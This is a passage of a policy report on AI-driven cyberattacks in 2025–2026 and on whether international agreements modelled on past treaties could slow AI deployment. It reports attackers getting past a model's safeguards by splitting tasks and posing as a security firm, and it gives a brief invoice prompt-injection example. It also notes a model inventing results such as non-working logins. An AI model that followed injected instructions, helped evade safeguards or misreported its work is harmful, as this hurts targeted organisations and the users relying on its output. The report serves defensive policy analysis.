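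This kind of supervision depends on a capable regulator with access to the company. Banks, airlines and hospitals usually have one, but a software company that supplies all three may not, even though one bad update from its agents could reach thousands of customers. Europe has begun to address this in finance, where regulators can now directly inspect 19 critical technology suppliers they named in November 2025, including the cloud businesses of Amazon, Google and Microsoft. Most other sectors have no equivalent supervision of their suppliers.

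## How do attackers adopt AI, and could an agreement slow them?

Audits, licences and incident reports work on organisations that a regulator can find and punish. Criminals hide from regulators, and state-backed hackers work for governments that protect them. If both adopt AI quickly whatever the rules are, slowing everyone else might leave companies less able to defend themselves.

### From single tasks to whole operations

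Much of the evidence on how attackers use AI comes from the companies whose services they misuse. In January 2025 Google's threat intelligence group reported that state-backed hackers from Iran, China, North Korea and Russia used its Gemini model to research targets, fix code and write messages. They worked faster but gained no new abilities. By November 2025 the group had found malicious programs that query a language model while they run. Russian state hackers had used one of them against Ukraine, and it got its commands from Qwen, a Chinese open-weight model.

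Anthropic warned in August 2025 that criminals were using AI to carry out attacks, as well as to ask for advice. One had used Claude Code to steal data from at least 17 organisations and demand ransoms. A month later the company detected a Chinese state-backed group whose AI agents did 80–90% of the work. People stepped in fewer than seven times, according to TechRadar's *Agentic attacks demand agentic defenses*. The group had got past Claude's safeguards by splitting the attack into harmless-looking tasks and pretending to be a security firm. It targeted about 30 organisations and broke into a few. Claude also invented some results, including logins that didn't work, so the attackers had the same reliability problems as other users.

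Anthropic later studied 832 accounts that it had banned for hacking-related misuse between March 2025 and March 2026. Based on percentages quoted by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, about 560 of them had used AI to write malware, but only about 54 had used it to move around inside a network they had already entered. Anthropic concluded that the most dangerous attackers now stand out for orchestration, the ability to have AI run many steps as one operation, and no longer for technical skill.

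In its next threat report, covering December 2025 to August 2026, Anthropic (2026) said AI's role had changed "from assistant to orchestrator". In one case, hackers linked to Russia's foreign intelligence service targeted more than 20 government, diplomatic and defence organisations, according to *Anthropic caught Russia-linked spies using Claude in hacking operations* (Martin, 2026). In another, CyberScoop reported, Chinese undergraduates produced exploits, which are programs that take advantage of a software flaw.

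These reports are good evidence of what attackers can do, but not of how often they do it. Anthropic sees only the misuse of its own models, and Mishcon de Reya notes that the most skilled attackers may choose open-weight models to avoid monitoring. The 832 accounts are only those Anthropic caught, so the percentages partly reflect what its detectors find best. Martin adds that the company gave no overall figures on misuse. Microsoft sees somewhat more because it also sells security software, so it can detect attacks on its customers that use another developer's model. PYMNTS's *AI Cyberattacks Leave Businesses Less Time to Respond* summarises recent reports from Microsoft and others, in which agents scan exposed systems, try passwords and change their approach when they meet resistance, sometimes within minutes.

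### What happened in autumn 2026

On 24 November the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reported "a marked rise" since September in AI-assisted attacks (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*). The attackers were using software frameworks, most prominently ARTEX, that send a group of agents to probe a target. Such frameworks began as legitimate tools for penetration testing, in which a company pays someone to try to break into its systems. Attackers pair them with cheap open models or with closed models accessed through illegal resellers. The agents are faster, cheaper and more thorough than people working without them. For now they are also easy to detect, because they generate so much activity.

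Japan has the clearest numbers. Companies there must report leaks of personal data to the Personal Information Protection Commission within three to five days of discovering them. The commission received fewer than 200 reports of cyberattacks a month until June, 303 in September and 830 in the first 16 days of October, according to Jiji Press' *Information on 260 M. People in Japan Compromised since April*. The daily average rose from about 10 reports in September to about 52 in October. These counts leave out finance and telecoms.

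Some of that jump may come from a few large attacks. *Double Trouble*, an article on Nippon.com, notes that one attack on a cloud provider can affect many of its customers. In early October, ransomware disabled services for 495 clients of one Japanese provider, according to The Straits Times' *Millions of personal records in Japan, South Korea exposed*. The commission has not measured how many of the leaks involved AI.

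On 5 December, the FBI issued its own warning that attackers using AI had targeted critical infrastructure around the world, including government and law enforcement, since at least October (Skinner, 2026, *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks targeting U.S. government*). The FBI did not name the attackers or give a count. Its advice includes cutting off compromised systems automatically and having a person approve payments (Constantin, 2026, *FBI says ARTEX shows a shift to 'largely automated cyberattacks'*).

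None of the three agencies measured how much of the increase AI caused. But they work from different information, and all date the change to September or October. It's very likely that attacks rose sharply and that AI agents played a large part.

### More attacks, or new kinds of attack?

So far AI seems to have brought more attacks of familiar kinds. The NCSC found that attackers were exploiting no new weaknesses, and that the tools gave them nothing a typical attacker couldn't already get. The agents look for weaknesses such as leaked passwords, default logins and badly protected connections between programs. The agency's annual review, for the year to August 2026, found no case of AI enabling a new class of attack, according to techUK's *AI didn’t create the weaknesses, it’s revealed them* (2026). ITPro's *‘AI is accelerating a cybersecurity problem many organizations already had’* reports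 that 88% of incidents at large organisations began in one of four ordinary ways, such as phishing or the misuse of a valid account.

This could change soon. NCSC's *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026) was published on 1 December, after two AI models solved the hardest hacking test that the UK's AI Security Institute had built. The institute had planted no flaw, according to KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026), so the models had to work out their own way in. A real company should be harder to break into, since such tests usually have no staff watching for intruders, but a model that finds its own way through a network is still a different problem from one that tries default passwords.

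An agreement on future model releases might delay attacks that need a model better than today's, but it would not take away the models behind the autumn attacks, which anyone can already download. Better basic security would stop most of those attacks, and each country can require that domestically.

### Would restraint help attackers?

An agreement to delay AI deployment could slow only those who obey it. Suppose governments agree that companies must wait six months before they give a new agent access to live systems. An Irish payments company complies, so its security team has to read the logs by hand. Meanwhile, a criminal group ignores the rule and uses its agents to search the company's network day and night.

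Defenders adopt more slowly even without such a rule. Attackers can let an agent try anything because they don't care what breaks. If a defender's agent wrongly shuts down a server, it harms the company it is meant to protect. Dave Chismon, the NCSC's chief technology officer for architecture, called this "an inconvenient truth" in ITPro's *NCSC talks up agents for cyber defense*, because it means AI-enabled attacks will grow while automated defence may struggle to keep up.

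The argument is strong for the security team, and an agreement could deal with that by exempting defensive uses. It's much weaker for the rest of the company, because an agent that writes marketing copy or settles disputed payments doesn't protect anyone from hackers. Most of the NCSC's advice on defending against ARTEX doesn't involve AI, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Shares Guidance to Tackle Agentic Threat From ARTEX-Like Tools*. The NCSC advises companies to find out which of their systems can be reached from the internet, close the ones that needn't be open, limit how many requests an account can make, and plant fake passwords that raise an alarm when someone tries them.

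Attackers don't fully control their own pace because they depend on models that other people train. Even Russian state hackers adapt open models instead of building their own, according to ITPro's *The NCSC says AI-powered cyber attacks are coming for UK firms*. If a lab holds back a model for six months, attackers can't use it during that time unless they steal it. Attackers who rely on open-weight models, which Epoch AI puts six to seven months behind in cybersecurity, would probably also improve more slowly. But the delay wouldn't affect a group that is content with ARTEX and a model it has already downloaded.

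Hurried adoption also gives attackers more to attack. Suppose the Irish company lets an agent read suppliers' invoices and pay them. An attacker sends an invoice with hidden text that gives a new account number for the supplier. The model receives its instructions and the invoice as one stream of text and may not tell them apart, so it may pay the attacker. Security researchers call this prompt injection, and it requires no break-in. A rule that a person must phone the supplier before any account number is changed would stop this attack.

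The cyber agencies of the US, the UK, Canada, Australia and New Zealand published joint guidance on AI agents in May 2026. The British summary advises companies to start with small pilots and never to give an agent unrestricted access to critical systems, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Publishes Guidance on Securing Agentic AI Use*. The annual review by Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) lists employees' use of unapproved AI tools as a way in for attackers.

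On balance, slower adoption of agents with broad access would probably help defenders, as long as security teams are exempt from any limits on how fast they adopt AI. The exemption would need policing, because a company that wanted to move faster could call almost any automation a security measure.

### A head start for defenders

If attackers and defenders will eventually have the same models, defenders benefit from getting them first. Anthropic tried this in April 2026 with Claude Mythos Preview, a model that could find and exploit software flaws better than all but the most skilled people. It limited access to 11 launch partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, and more than 40 other organisations that maintain critical software, according to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026). Anthropic expected others to develop similar abilities soon and wanted the flaws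 fixed by then. OpenAI restricted its GPT-5.5-Cyber model in a similar way, according to The Hacker News (2026).

The model found flaws almost immediately, including a 27-year-old one in the OpenBSD operating system, but fixing them has been much slower. Anthropic (2026) keeps a public count for open-source software, whose code anyone can read and whose maintainers are often volunteers.

| Stage, as of 2 November 2026 | Findings |
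|---|---|
| Possible flaws found by Claude models | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by outside security firms | 6,376 |
| Confirmed as real by those firms | 6,009 |
| Reported to maintainers, including 3,225 without outside review | 5,087 |
| Fixed by maintainers | 629 |

Maintainers had fixed about 12% of the flaws reported to them. In *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), the security company VulnCheck counted only 217 fixes. Cornelißen (2026), in *Glasswing*, traced the difference to how each side counts. VulnCheck counted the flaws that Anthropic's ledger marks as fixed, while Anthropic's higher figure includes every flaw for which a maintainer has published a fix, even if the maintainer never answered the report. VulnCheck sells data on vulnerabilities and Anthropic sells the model, so both have an interest in the result. Most of the reported flaws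 were still open by either count.

Some of the reports wasted maintainers' time. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the widely used program curl, checked 34 of the 45 reports he had received and found that 19 described no vulnerability, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026). He confirmed six as low-severity flaws. Techzine's *Anthropic's Mythos finds 10,000 critical software flaws* reported that by May some maintainers had asked Anthropic to send its reports more slowly.

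The open-source count probably makes the project look worse than it is, because outsiders can't see what the partners fix in their own products. Mozilla, which has paid staff and controls its own releases, found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of the Firefox browser. CNA's *Anthropic opens its most powerful AI models to more security teams* says the partners reported in a survey that they had found at least 129,000 verified flaws between April and July, but that figure doesn't show how many were fixed.

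A large store of unfixed flaws is also dangerous in itself. In IT Brew's *Security pros see Anthropic’s AI assistance as boost for bug fixers—mostly* (2026), Nick Reese of New York University called it "a big target" for spies and criminals. By November, outside firms had confirmed 6,009 flaws, but Anthropic had passed along only 1,862 of the findings that went through their review. Some of the rest were duplicates, and others were waiting because nobody had time to write them up.

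It's hard to say whether the head start has prevented any attacks. VulnCheck found that attackers had used only two of the 442 published flaws that Anthropic is credited with finding. That might mean the owners fixed the flaws in time, or that attackers never wanted them.

The value of a head start depends on how quickly people use it. Suppose maintainers fix a tenth of the remaining flaws each month. After six months 53% are still open (0.9^6), and after a year 28%. If they fixed a fifth each month, only 26% would be open after six months. Doubling the speed of repair therefore achieves about as much as doubling the length of the head start, and it doesn't require other countries to agree. One way to speed up repair would be to pay more maintainers. Anthropic committed up to $100 million in credits for using its model, but gave open-source organisations only $4 million in cash. Hospitals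 and other users also have to install the fixes before they are protected.

According to Techzine, Anthropic later extended access to about 150 more organisations in over 15 countries, reportedly including NATO and the EU's cybersecurity agency. Since October it has offered three levels of access, and it and the US government jointly vet applicants for the least restricted. A power company in Kenya or Brazil therefore depends on a foreign company and a foreign government for this kind of help. The US order in June also cut off defenders who were using Mythos 5. An agreement could promise defenders in every participating country access on the same terms.

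### Criminals

The main treaty on computer crime is the Budapest Convention, which the Council of Europe opened for signature in 2001. It has about 80 members, including the United States, Japan and the UK, but not China or Russia. Members must criminalise breaking into computers, preserve electronic evidence quickly when another member asks, and keep a contact point open around the clock. These duties apply whether or not the criminal used AI, so using an AI agent to break into a bank's computers is the same offence as doing it by hand.

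The convention also covers hacking tools, but its limits help attackers who use AI. Members must prohibit making or selling a program designed primarily for computer crime, but only if the person intends a crime, and the convention exempts authorised testing. Publishing a framework that began as a testing tool is therefore probably legal in most countries, and publishing a general-purpose model certainly is.

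The UN Convention against Cybercrime could bring in more countries. The General Assembly adopted it in December 2024, and about 70 countries signed it in Hanoi in October 2025, including China, Russia and the UK but not the United States. The treaty takes effect 90 days after the fortieth country ratifies it. The UN's convention against corruption needed 30 ratifications and took two years to get them, so this one is unlikely to take effect before late 2027.

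Human rights groups object that governments could use the UN treaty to pursue their critics, because it lets countries request electronic evidence on any crime that carries at least four years in prison. The treaty may also do little about the criminals who matter most. A country can still refuse to extradite its own citizens, as Russia's constitution requires, although it should then consider prosecuting them itself. Russia's police could act against ransomware gangs, but its government usually chose not to let them. In January 2022 Russia arrested members of the REvil gang at America's request, but this cooperation ended when it invaded Ukraine the following month.

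Neither treaty limits which AI models a person may use, so they would slow criminals' adoption of AI only by making arrest more likely. Joint action against people who resell access to models would affect adoption more directly. In December 2024 Microsoft sued a group that had stolen customers' access keys, used them to reach OpenAI models on Microsoft's cloud, and sold that access with tools for bypassing the safeguards. Microsoft later named alleged developers in Iran, the UK, Hong Kong and Vietnam. The group's buyers mostly wanted images that the safeguards block, but hackers can buy access the same way.

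Selling stolen keys is already a crime under the Budapest Convention. A reseller who opens accounts honestly and then breaks the provider's terms is harder to prosecute. Providers in different countries could share details of known resellers and jointly refuse to serve them, which would add to the customer checks that some already make.

Police can also seize the computers that attackers rent. The company Infrawatch has tracked attack frameworks running on 8,105 machines, though some presumably belong to legitimate testers. In February 2024 police from ten countries took down 34 servers of the LockBit ransomware group. LockBit was back online within a week, but by May the number of criminals working with it had fallen from 194 to 69, according to Britain's National Crime Agency. Similar operations against AI-assisted groups would probably slow them for some months. The operations would also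 push criminals towards running open-weight models on their own machines, which takes more effort but can't be cut off by a provider.

### States

Police cooperation can't do much about hackers who work for a government. States have instead agreed on voluntary norms for their own behavior. A group of UN experts proposed 11 norms in 2015, and all UN members have since endorsed them. Under these norms, a state should not deliberately damage another country's critical infrastructure in peacetime, for example, or knowingly let others use its territory for such attacks. In 2025 members agreed to set up a permanent forum to discuss the norms.

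The norms do not forbid spying. American officials suspect that hackers linked to China used ARTEX to enter an unclassified CIA system, an FBI database and the Agriculture Department, according to Hindustan Times' *FBI warns AI helping hackers automate attacks on US targets*. US agencies have not confirmed this publicly, and China denies it. If the suspicion is right, China was spying, as the United States also does. The Chinese embassy responded by calling for "new international rules" on cybersecurity but did not propose any.

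Governments have tried a narrower agreement once. In September 2015, while the United States was threatening sanctions, Presidents Obama and Xi agreed that neither government would steal trade secrets through hacking to help its companies. The security company FireEye found fewer Chinese break-ins the following year, but the decline had started in mid-2014, before the agreement. By 2018, American officials were accusing China of breaking its promise. At best, the agreement reduced one kind of hacking for a few years.

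AI will probably make such promises harder to enforce. Investigators used to recognise a state's hackers partly by their skill and custom tools. When a student, a ransomware gang and an intelligence service all use the same framework, those clues are less useful, and a government can deny responsibility more easily.

States have a selfish reason to keep control of the agents they use. In 2017 Russian military hackers released NotPetya, malicious software aimed at Ukraine. It spread around the world, caused damage that the White House put at $10 billion, and hit Russian companies too. An agent that chooses its own targets could spread in the same way. Governments might therefore accept a norm against releasing agents that nobody can stop from attacking, much as Trump and Xi accepted human involvement in major military operations. Nobody could check compliance in advance, but investigators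 could often tell afterwards whether an agent had a working off switch.

### Shared rules for releasing models

Criminals and most states depend on models that a few labs release, so rules for those releases could slow both. The United States and China have each taken steps toward such rules on their own, the United States with its June order on Anthropic's models and China with its draft ban on exporting AI with strong hacking abilities. Both measures are meant to keep dangerous tools from foreigners, and they restrict foreign defenders, such as a hospital's security team, in the same way as foreign criminal gangs.

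A shared rule could give defenders access to new models before attackers. Labs would run the same hacking test on each new model, such as the one from the AI Security Institute. If a model scored above a set level, vetted defenders in all participating countries would get it some months before everyone else. The rule would have to cover open-weight models too, since a single lab that published its weights early would end the defenders' head start. Because so few labs can train such models, this agreement should be easier to reach than one that needs every country. China's labs would give up some of the attention they get by publishing quickly, and would presumably want something in return, perhaps the same early access that American defenders get.

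The rule would do least to restrain the governments that host the strongest labs. During the waiting period, their intelligence agencies could use an unreleased model against countries that don't have it yet. The United States and China would have to trust each other not to do this, or give each other's defenders access at the same time.

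## What do past agreements on widely used technologies show?

A rule for releasing models would bind a few labs, much as arms control binds a few governments, but a limit on how companies use AI would have to reach millions of them. Governments have attempted fewer agreements of that kind. Five examples cover refrigerants, chemicals, working hours, bank accounts and hacking tools.

### The Montreal Protocol

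In the 1980s, people worldwide used chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) in refrigerators, foam and spray cans. These chemicals damage the ozone layer, which protects people from ultraviolet radiation. Only a few companies made CFCs, and DuPont alone made about a quarter of the world's supply. The Montreal Protocol of 1987 therefore limited how much each country could produce and import, and mostly left users alone.

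The Montreal Protocol's first timetable was modest. Richer countries had to freeze CFCs at their 1986 level in 1989, then cut them to 20% below that level from 1993 and 50% below it from 1998. Governments kept meeting, and as the scientific findings became more worrying and substitutes improved, they agreed to a full phase-out by 2000 and later brought the deadline forward to 1996. The OECD counts this procedure for gradual tightening among the treaty's main innovations. Developing countries that used few CFCs got ten extra years, and a fund paid for their new equipment. Members also limited CFC trade with non-members to keep factories from moving to those countries, according to the Centre for Public Impact's *The Montreal Protocol*. A non-member could avoid these limits by showing that it met the targets anyway.

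The treaty has ended over 99% of the production and use of the chemicals it controls, according to the World Meteorological Organization (WMO), which expects the ozone layer to return to its 1980 state around the middle of the century. Progress is hard to see in any single year. Unusual weather made the 2026 ozone hole the largest in a decade, but it could have been one to two million square miles larger at 2000 pollution levels, according to The Pulse of NH's *Ozone hole in 2026 is largest in a decade* (2026). A yearly count of AI accidents would probably be at least as noisy as the yearly size of the ozone hole.

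The treaty's main exemption covers chemicals that factories turn into other products. Negotiators exempted them because they assumed that only 0.5% would escape and that this use would decline. *Continuing Industrial Emissions are Delaying the Recovery of the Stratospheric Ozone Layer* (Reimann, Western and colleagues, 2026) estimates that 3.6% typically escapes, which could delay the ozone layer's recovery by about seven years. The exempt use grew by 163% between 2000 and 2024, according to Down To Earth's *Repair delayed* (2026). An AI agreement that exempted companies' internal tools because few companies had them would take the same kind of risk.

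Some producers also cheated. In 2018 scientists reported that emissions of one banned chemical, CFC-11, had been rising since about 2012, and they later traced roughly half of the increase to eastern China. Emissions fell again after the discovery. The EIA, a group that investigates environmental crime, writes that the episode exposed weaknesses in the treaty's controls (EIA, 2025). Still, air samples revealed a violation that no government had reported, whereas no instrument can detect unreported violations involving AI agents.

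AI providers resemble the CFC producers in that a few of them supply many users. The comparison is weaker for the users, because a refrigerator company wanted cold air and didn't care which chemical produced it, while a company that lets an AI agent work unsupervised often wants the autonomy that a rule would take away. CFCs also had to be made in a factory, whereas anyone with an open-weight model can copy it.

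### The Chemical Weapons Convention

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, defines weapons by purpose so that it can ban them without banning the chemical industry. Any toxic chemical counts as a weapon unless its owner holds it for a permitted purpose, such as medicine or farming, in a type and quantity that fit that purpose. A waterworks, for example, may keep chlorine to treat water, but nobody may put it in a bomb. The definition also covers poisons that nobody has invented yet. A ban on using AI agents to hack hospitals could also be based on purpose, so that it applied whatever model the agents ran on.

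Inspectors can't observe what a chemical is intended for, so the Chemical Weapons Convention also lists specific chemicals and sets quantities that trigger oversight. Phosgene, for example, was a weapon in the First World War and is now used to make plastics. A government must declare any plant that makes more than 30 tonnes of it a year, and international inspectors may visit plants that make more than 200. They carry out about 240 industry inspections in a normal year, under rules that protect trade secrets. Members also may not sell the more dangerous listed chemicals to countries outside the treaty. American chemical companies urged the Senate to ratify the treaty, partly because they would otherwise have lost export sales.

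The Chemical Weapons Convention gave members ten years to destroy their chemical weapons. The largest owners, Russia and the United States, missed that deadline by years, but declared that they had finished in 2017 and 2023 respectively. Together, members destroyed more than 72,000 tonnes. The treaty did much less to stop a government that was willing to lie. Syria joined in 2013, and international investigators later found that its forces had used sarin and chlorine. Any member can demand an inspection of another at short notice, but none did in the treaty's first 25 years.

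The Chemical Weapons Convention is probably the best evidence that ordinary companies will let foreign inspectors in. But its inspectors could measure chemicals in tonnes, and AI use has no equally good measure. The politics were also easier than they would be for AI agents, since no legitimate business depended on selling nerve gas and most armies had lost interest in it.

### Working hours

Governments created the International Labour Organization (ILO) in 1919 partly because they feared losing out to competitors, a fear now shared by employers who adopt AI. According to the ILO's constitution, a country's failure to adopt humane working conditions is "an obstacle in the way of other nations" that want to improve theirs. The organisation's first convention, adopted that year in Washington, limited work in industry to eight hours a day and 48 a week.

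Few countries committed to the convention. Hansard's *Washington Hours Convention*, from the official record of the British Parliament, reports that by 1930 nine had ratified it outright and five conditionally. By 1938 the numbers were 18 and four. The conditions listed in Hansard (1938) explain much of this reluctance. France would apply the convention only once Germany and Britain had ratified it. Italy was waiting for Germany, Britain, Belgium, France and Switzerland, and Austria for its neighbours and all the leading industrial countries of Europe.

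A conditional promise is a sensible answer to this problem, because a country that makes one risks nothing if its rivals refuse. It failed here because the two countries that mattered most never ratified. In a parliamentary debate, an MP complained that the British government had decided to scrap the convention (Hansard, 1928). A similar promise about AI agents would have to name the United States and China, and would likewise take effect only if both joined.

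Working hours fell even without ratification. In 1924 the British labour minister told Parliament that France, Belgium, Japan, Italy and Poland all limited hours by law or decree without having ratified the convention (Hansard, 1924). He added that most countries at the Washington conference had taken steps to change their laws within a year. The convention may have encouraged them by setting a common target, but strong unions and postwar politics also favoured shorter hours. Fear of competition did not stop these countries from acting first.

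Later research also suggests that the fear is often exaggerated. Robert Flanagan of Stanford compared about 100 countries between 1980 and 1999 and found that ratifying ILO standards had no effect on labour costs, exports or foreign investment, according to Gardiner (2002). Ratification had no effect on later working conditions either. Countries with better conditions went on to ratify more, so they were mostly promising what they already did. *The impact of ILO conventions on worker rights* (Peksen and Blanton, 2017) even found that countries that ratified the core conventions respected workers' rights less. Those conventions don't cover working hours, and the correlation doesn't prove that ratification reduced respect for workers' rights.

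An average over 100 countries can hide an industry that relocates easily, though. Jamaica gained many clothing factories in the 1990s and then lost much of that work. *Working Time and International Competitiveness* (Hagen, 2005) tentatively attributes the loss to Jamaica's refusal to waive its 40-hour limit when nearby countries allowed a longer week. It also shows how the 48-hour week eventually gained some force. From 1984 the United States made trade preferences for developing countries depend on acceptable working conditions, which officials took to include a 48-hour week, and many clothing brands wrote the same limit into their supplier codes.

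The ILO has now begun to regulate automation directly. In June 2026 its members adopted Convention 193 on platform work, such as food delivery and data labelling, by 406 votes to 8 with 36 abstentions, according to Human Rights Watch's *ILO Adopts Landmark Treaty on Gig Work* (2026). Platforms would have to disclose automated decisions about workers and offer review by a person. The convention was adopted three years after the subject was placed on the agenda, which is fast for a treaty but slow compared with AI. National Law Review's *ILO Adopts First Global Labor Standard for Platform Work* (2026) reports that the American government voted against it and that Britain and India abstained. The convention binds only countries that ratify it, so its reach could be limited if few do.

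Of the five cases, working hours come closest to AI deployment in motive and in the number of employers involved. But people who work 60 hours a week know it and can complain to a union or an inspector, while employees who use an unapproved AI tool to finish early have no reason to report it.

### The Financial Action Task Force

The Financial Action Task Force (FATF) has had much more influence without any treaty. The G7, a group of seven large economies, created it in 1989 to fight money laundering. It publishes 40 recommendations, for example that banks should verify their customers' identities and report suspicious payments. Countries assess each other against these, and FATF publishes the results. A country with serious gaps goes on a public "grey list" while it carries out an agreed plan to fix them, and the worst cases go on a blacklist. Foreign banks then examine listed countries'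 payments more closely or stop handling them.

Publicly naming uncooperative countries can work quickly. In 2000 and 2001 the Financial Action Task Force (FATF) listed 23 countries and territories as uncooperative, and by October 2006 all of them had made enough changes to be removed. By comparison, the hours convention took 19 years to get 18 full ratifications. Banks and investors do most of the enforcement. Mizuho Kida and Simon Paetzold of the International Monetary Fund estimated in 2021 that being placed on FATF's grey list reduces the capital flowing into a country by an average of 7.6% of GDP.

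The Financial Action Task Force (FATF) has done far more to change laws than to reduce money laundering. In 2022 it reported that 76% of countries had satisfactorily put its recommendations into law, up from 36% ten years earlier. But 97% of the countries it had assessed scored low or moderate on how well banks and other companies prevented laundering. In 2011 the UN Office on Drugs and Crime estimated that authorities seize less than 1% of criminal money. Under a similar system for AI, every bank could easily have an inventory of its AI agents and a signed approval policy while nobody reads what they approve.

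The pressure also hurts people who have done nothing wrong. A bank that fears a large fine may find it cheaper to drop a whole group of customers than to check each one. In 2013 Barclays moved to close the accounts of companies that migrants used to send money to their families in Somalia, although there was almost no other way to send it. Charities have had similar trouble. If banks faced penalties for dealing with badly supervised AI agents, they might refuse software companies from Kenya or Bangladesh without checking how those companies work.

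FATF's method suits AI wherever a company needs something that others can withhold, such as a connection to a payment network. Cross-border business is hard without a bank that handles dollars or euros. A company that uses a downloaded model to write marketing copy doesn't depend on anyone in that way.

### The Wassenaar Arrangement

The Wassenaar Arrangement, founded in 1996, coordinates export controls on weapons and on technology with both civilian and military uses. It is not a treaty, and its 42 members agree on control lists by consensus and apply them through their own laws. In December 2013 they added tools for "intrusion software" to the lists, after reports that European companies had sold spyware to governments that used it against their critics.

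The members had to define spyware by what it does: it evades detection or defeats a device's protections, and then takes data or makes the device run someone else's instructions. They controlled the tools that create, deliver or direct such software. A company that tests a bank's defences uses tools that do all of this, because a test that the bank's antivirus program stops immediately reveals little. The test differs from an attack in that the bank agreed to it, which can't be determined from the code.

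The United States published a draft rule in May 2015 and received more than 260 comments, most of them hostile. Google warned that it might need thousands of licences. Researchers feared they would need a licence to tell a foreign manufacturer about a flaw in its product. That autumn, HP withdrew from a hacking contest in Japan because of the legal uncertainty. The United States renegotiated with the other members, who in 2017 exempted reporting flaws and responding to attacks. The American rule took effect in March 2022, more than eight years after the original agreement.

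No good figures exist on whether the Wassenaar Arrangement's export controls reduced spyware sales. The controls have helped some governments act against companies based in their own countries. Italy withdrew the general export licence of the spyware company Hacking Team in 2016, and in 2023 German prosecutors charged four former managers of FinFisher over an unlicensed sale to Turkey. Pegasus, the best-known spyware of those years, came from Israel, which follows the Wassenaar control lists but is not a member and approved the exports itself.

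AI attack frameworks such as ARTEX pose the same definition problem, since they too began as testing tools. China's draft controls on agents with strong hacking abilities will probably face it as well. Wassenaar is less relevant to ordinary business use because it covers exports of a specialised product and doesn't limit how a company uses software at home.

### What separates the stronger cases

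The Montreal Protocol clearly did best, and the Chemical Weapons Convention did well against declared stockpiles. FATF got governments to act but had little visible effect on the crime they were targeting. The hours convention and the intrusion software controls achieved the least. Five conditions explain much of this difference. The scores below are rough judgements, from 0 (absent) to 2 (strong). For AI, the last two rows rate what an agreement could plausibly arrange, because nobody has arranged it yet.

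| | Montreal | Chemical weapons | Working hours | FATF | Wassenaar | AI from providers | Open-weight AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Few suppliers | 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Acceptable substitutes | 2 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Visible violations | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Penalties for staying out | 2 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Gains for joining | 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 1 |

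The technology largely determines the first three rows, while negotiators have more control over the last two. Montreal's trade limits and fund were political decisions, and so were FATF's lists. Barrett's work on treaties explains why these measures matter, since they can make joining worthwhile for a country that would otherwise leave the work to others. FATF shows that penalties without the other conditions can get a law passed, but a government still can't penalise laundering it doesn't detect.

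Whether companies develop substitutes depends partly on whether they expect regulation. DuPont cut back its search for alternatives to CFCs in the early 1980s, when regulation seemed unlikely, and stepped it up again once a treaty looked possible. In March 1988, six months after the treaty was signed, it announced that it would stop making CFCs. Companies that give up unsupervised AI agents today have to accept either slower agents or tired human reviewers. A firm date for ending unsupervised changes to payment systems might likewise encourage companies to build better tools for reviewing agents' work.

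AI that companies reach through providers scores fairly well. A few labs and cloud hosts supply most of the leading models, keep records, and can cut customers off, as the American order in June showed. An agreement could also promise members reliable access, which may appeal to countries that lost two models overnight. The penalty gets only a 1 because a country that loses access can turn to open-weight models about seven months behind. CFC users who switched chemicals stopped doing the damage, but a company that switches from Claude to a downloaded model may carry on exactly as before, with no provider watching.

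For open-weight models, the point for few suppliers applies only before release, and the zeros reflect that no provider can see or stop their use after release. Both columns, however, describe control through the model. A regulator that controls access to a payment network or a hospital would score the same whichever kind of model a company uses.

### Would other cases give a different answer?

Hand-picked cases are weak evidence about what makes a treaty succeed. Anyone looking for a successful treaty finds the Montreal Protocol first, and knowing that it worked can bias how they score it. Five conditions that can each be present or absent allow 32 combinations, so many different theories could fit the same five cases.

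At least one simpler theory fits nearly as well. Perhaps agreements like these succeed when the most powerful country wants them, and the conditions in the table matter much less. The United States pushed hard for the Montreal Protocol, the Chemical Weapons Convention and FATF. It did not belong to the ILO when the hours convention needed support, and it took eight years to apply the intrusion software controls. If this theory is right, the prospects for AI are worse than the scores suggest, since President Trump has rejected global regulation of the technology.

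Steven Hoffman and colleagues provide broader but less detailed evidence in *International treaties have mostly failed to produce their intended effects* (2022), which combines 224 studies. Treaties on trade and finance were the exception, and enforcement mechanisms were the only design choice the researchers found that might make other kinds of treaty more effective. This supports the row on penalties and fits the success of Montreal's trade limits and FATF's lists. The paper does not test whether few suppliers or good substitutes matter. Those two conditions rest on a plausible mechanism and a few examples, so a government should trust them less.

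### How agreements end

An agreement meant to slow AI use for a while also needs a way to end. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, examined treaties on nuclear and biological weapons, warships, missile defence, the climate and the ozone layer. None specifies the conditions under which the treaty will have done its job and can end. Most instead set out how a country can leave early, and countries have done so in four of the eight cases. Japan left the 1922 naval treaty, North Korea left the nuclear non-proliferation treaty, and the United States left both the missile defence treaty and the Paris climate agreement. No country has left the Montreal Protocol, which protects the ozone layer.

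Finke proposes a five-year limit on the computing power used for training, during which a new organisation would work out the conditions for relaxing it. If members couldn't agree on those conditions by then, they could extend the limit for two years or end it. A country could withdraw in extraordinary circumstances with four months' notice. The fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far took around that long, so members would have time to respond if an outsider started to catch up. Finke expects that companies could probably keep deploying systems at least as powerful as today's.

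A limit on deployment would need different terms. A company can remove the checks on its agents in an afternoon, so no notice period would give other countries time to respond before use changes. But most economic gains from AI come slowly, so a country that left would gain little in its first few months, and the others could accept a one-year notice period. The exceptions are attacks and military uses, which could benefit a government at once.

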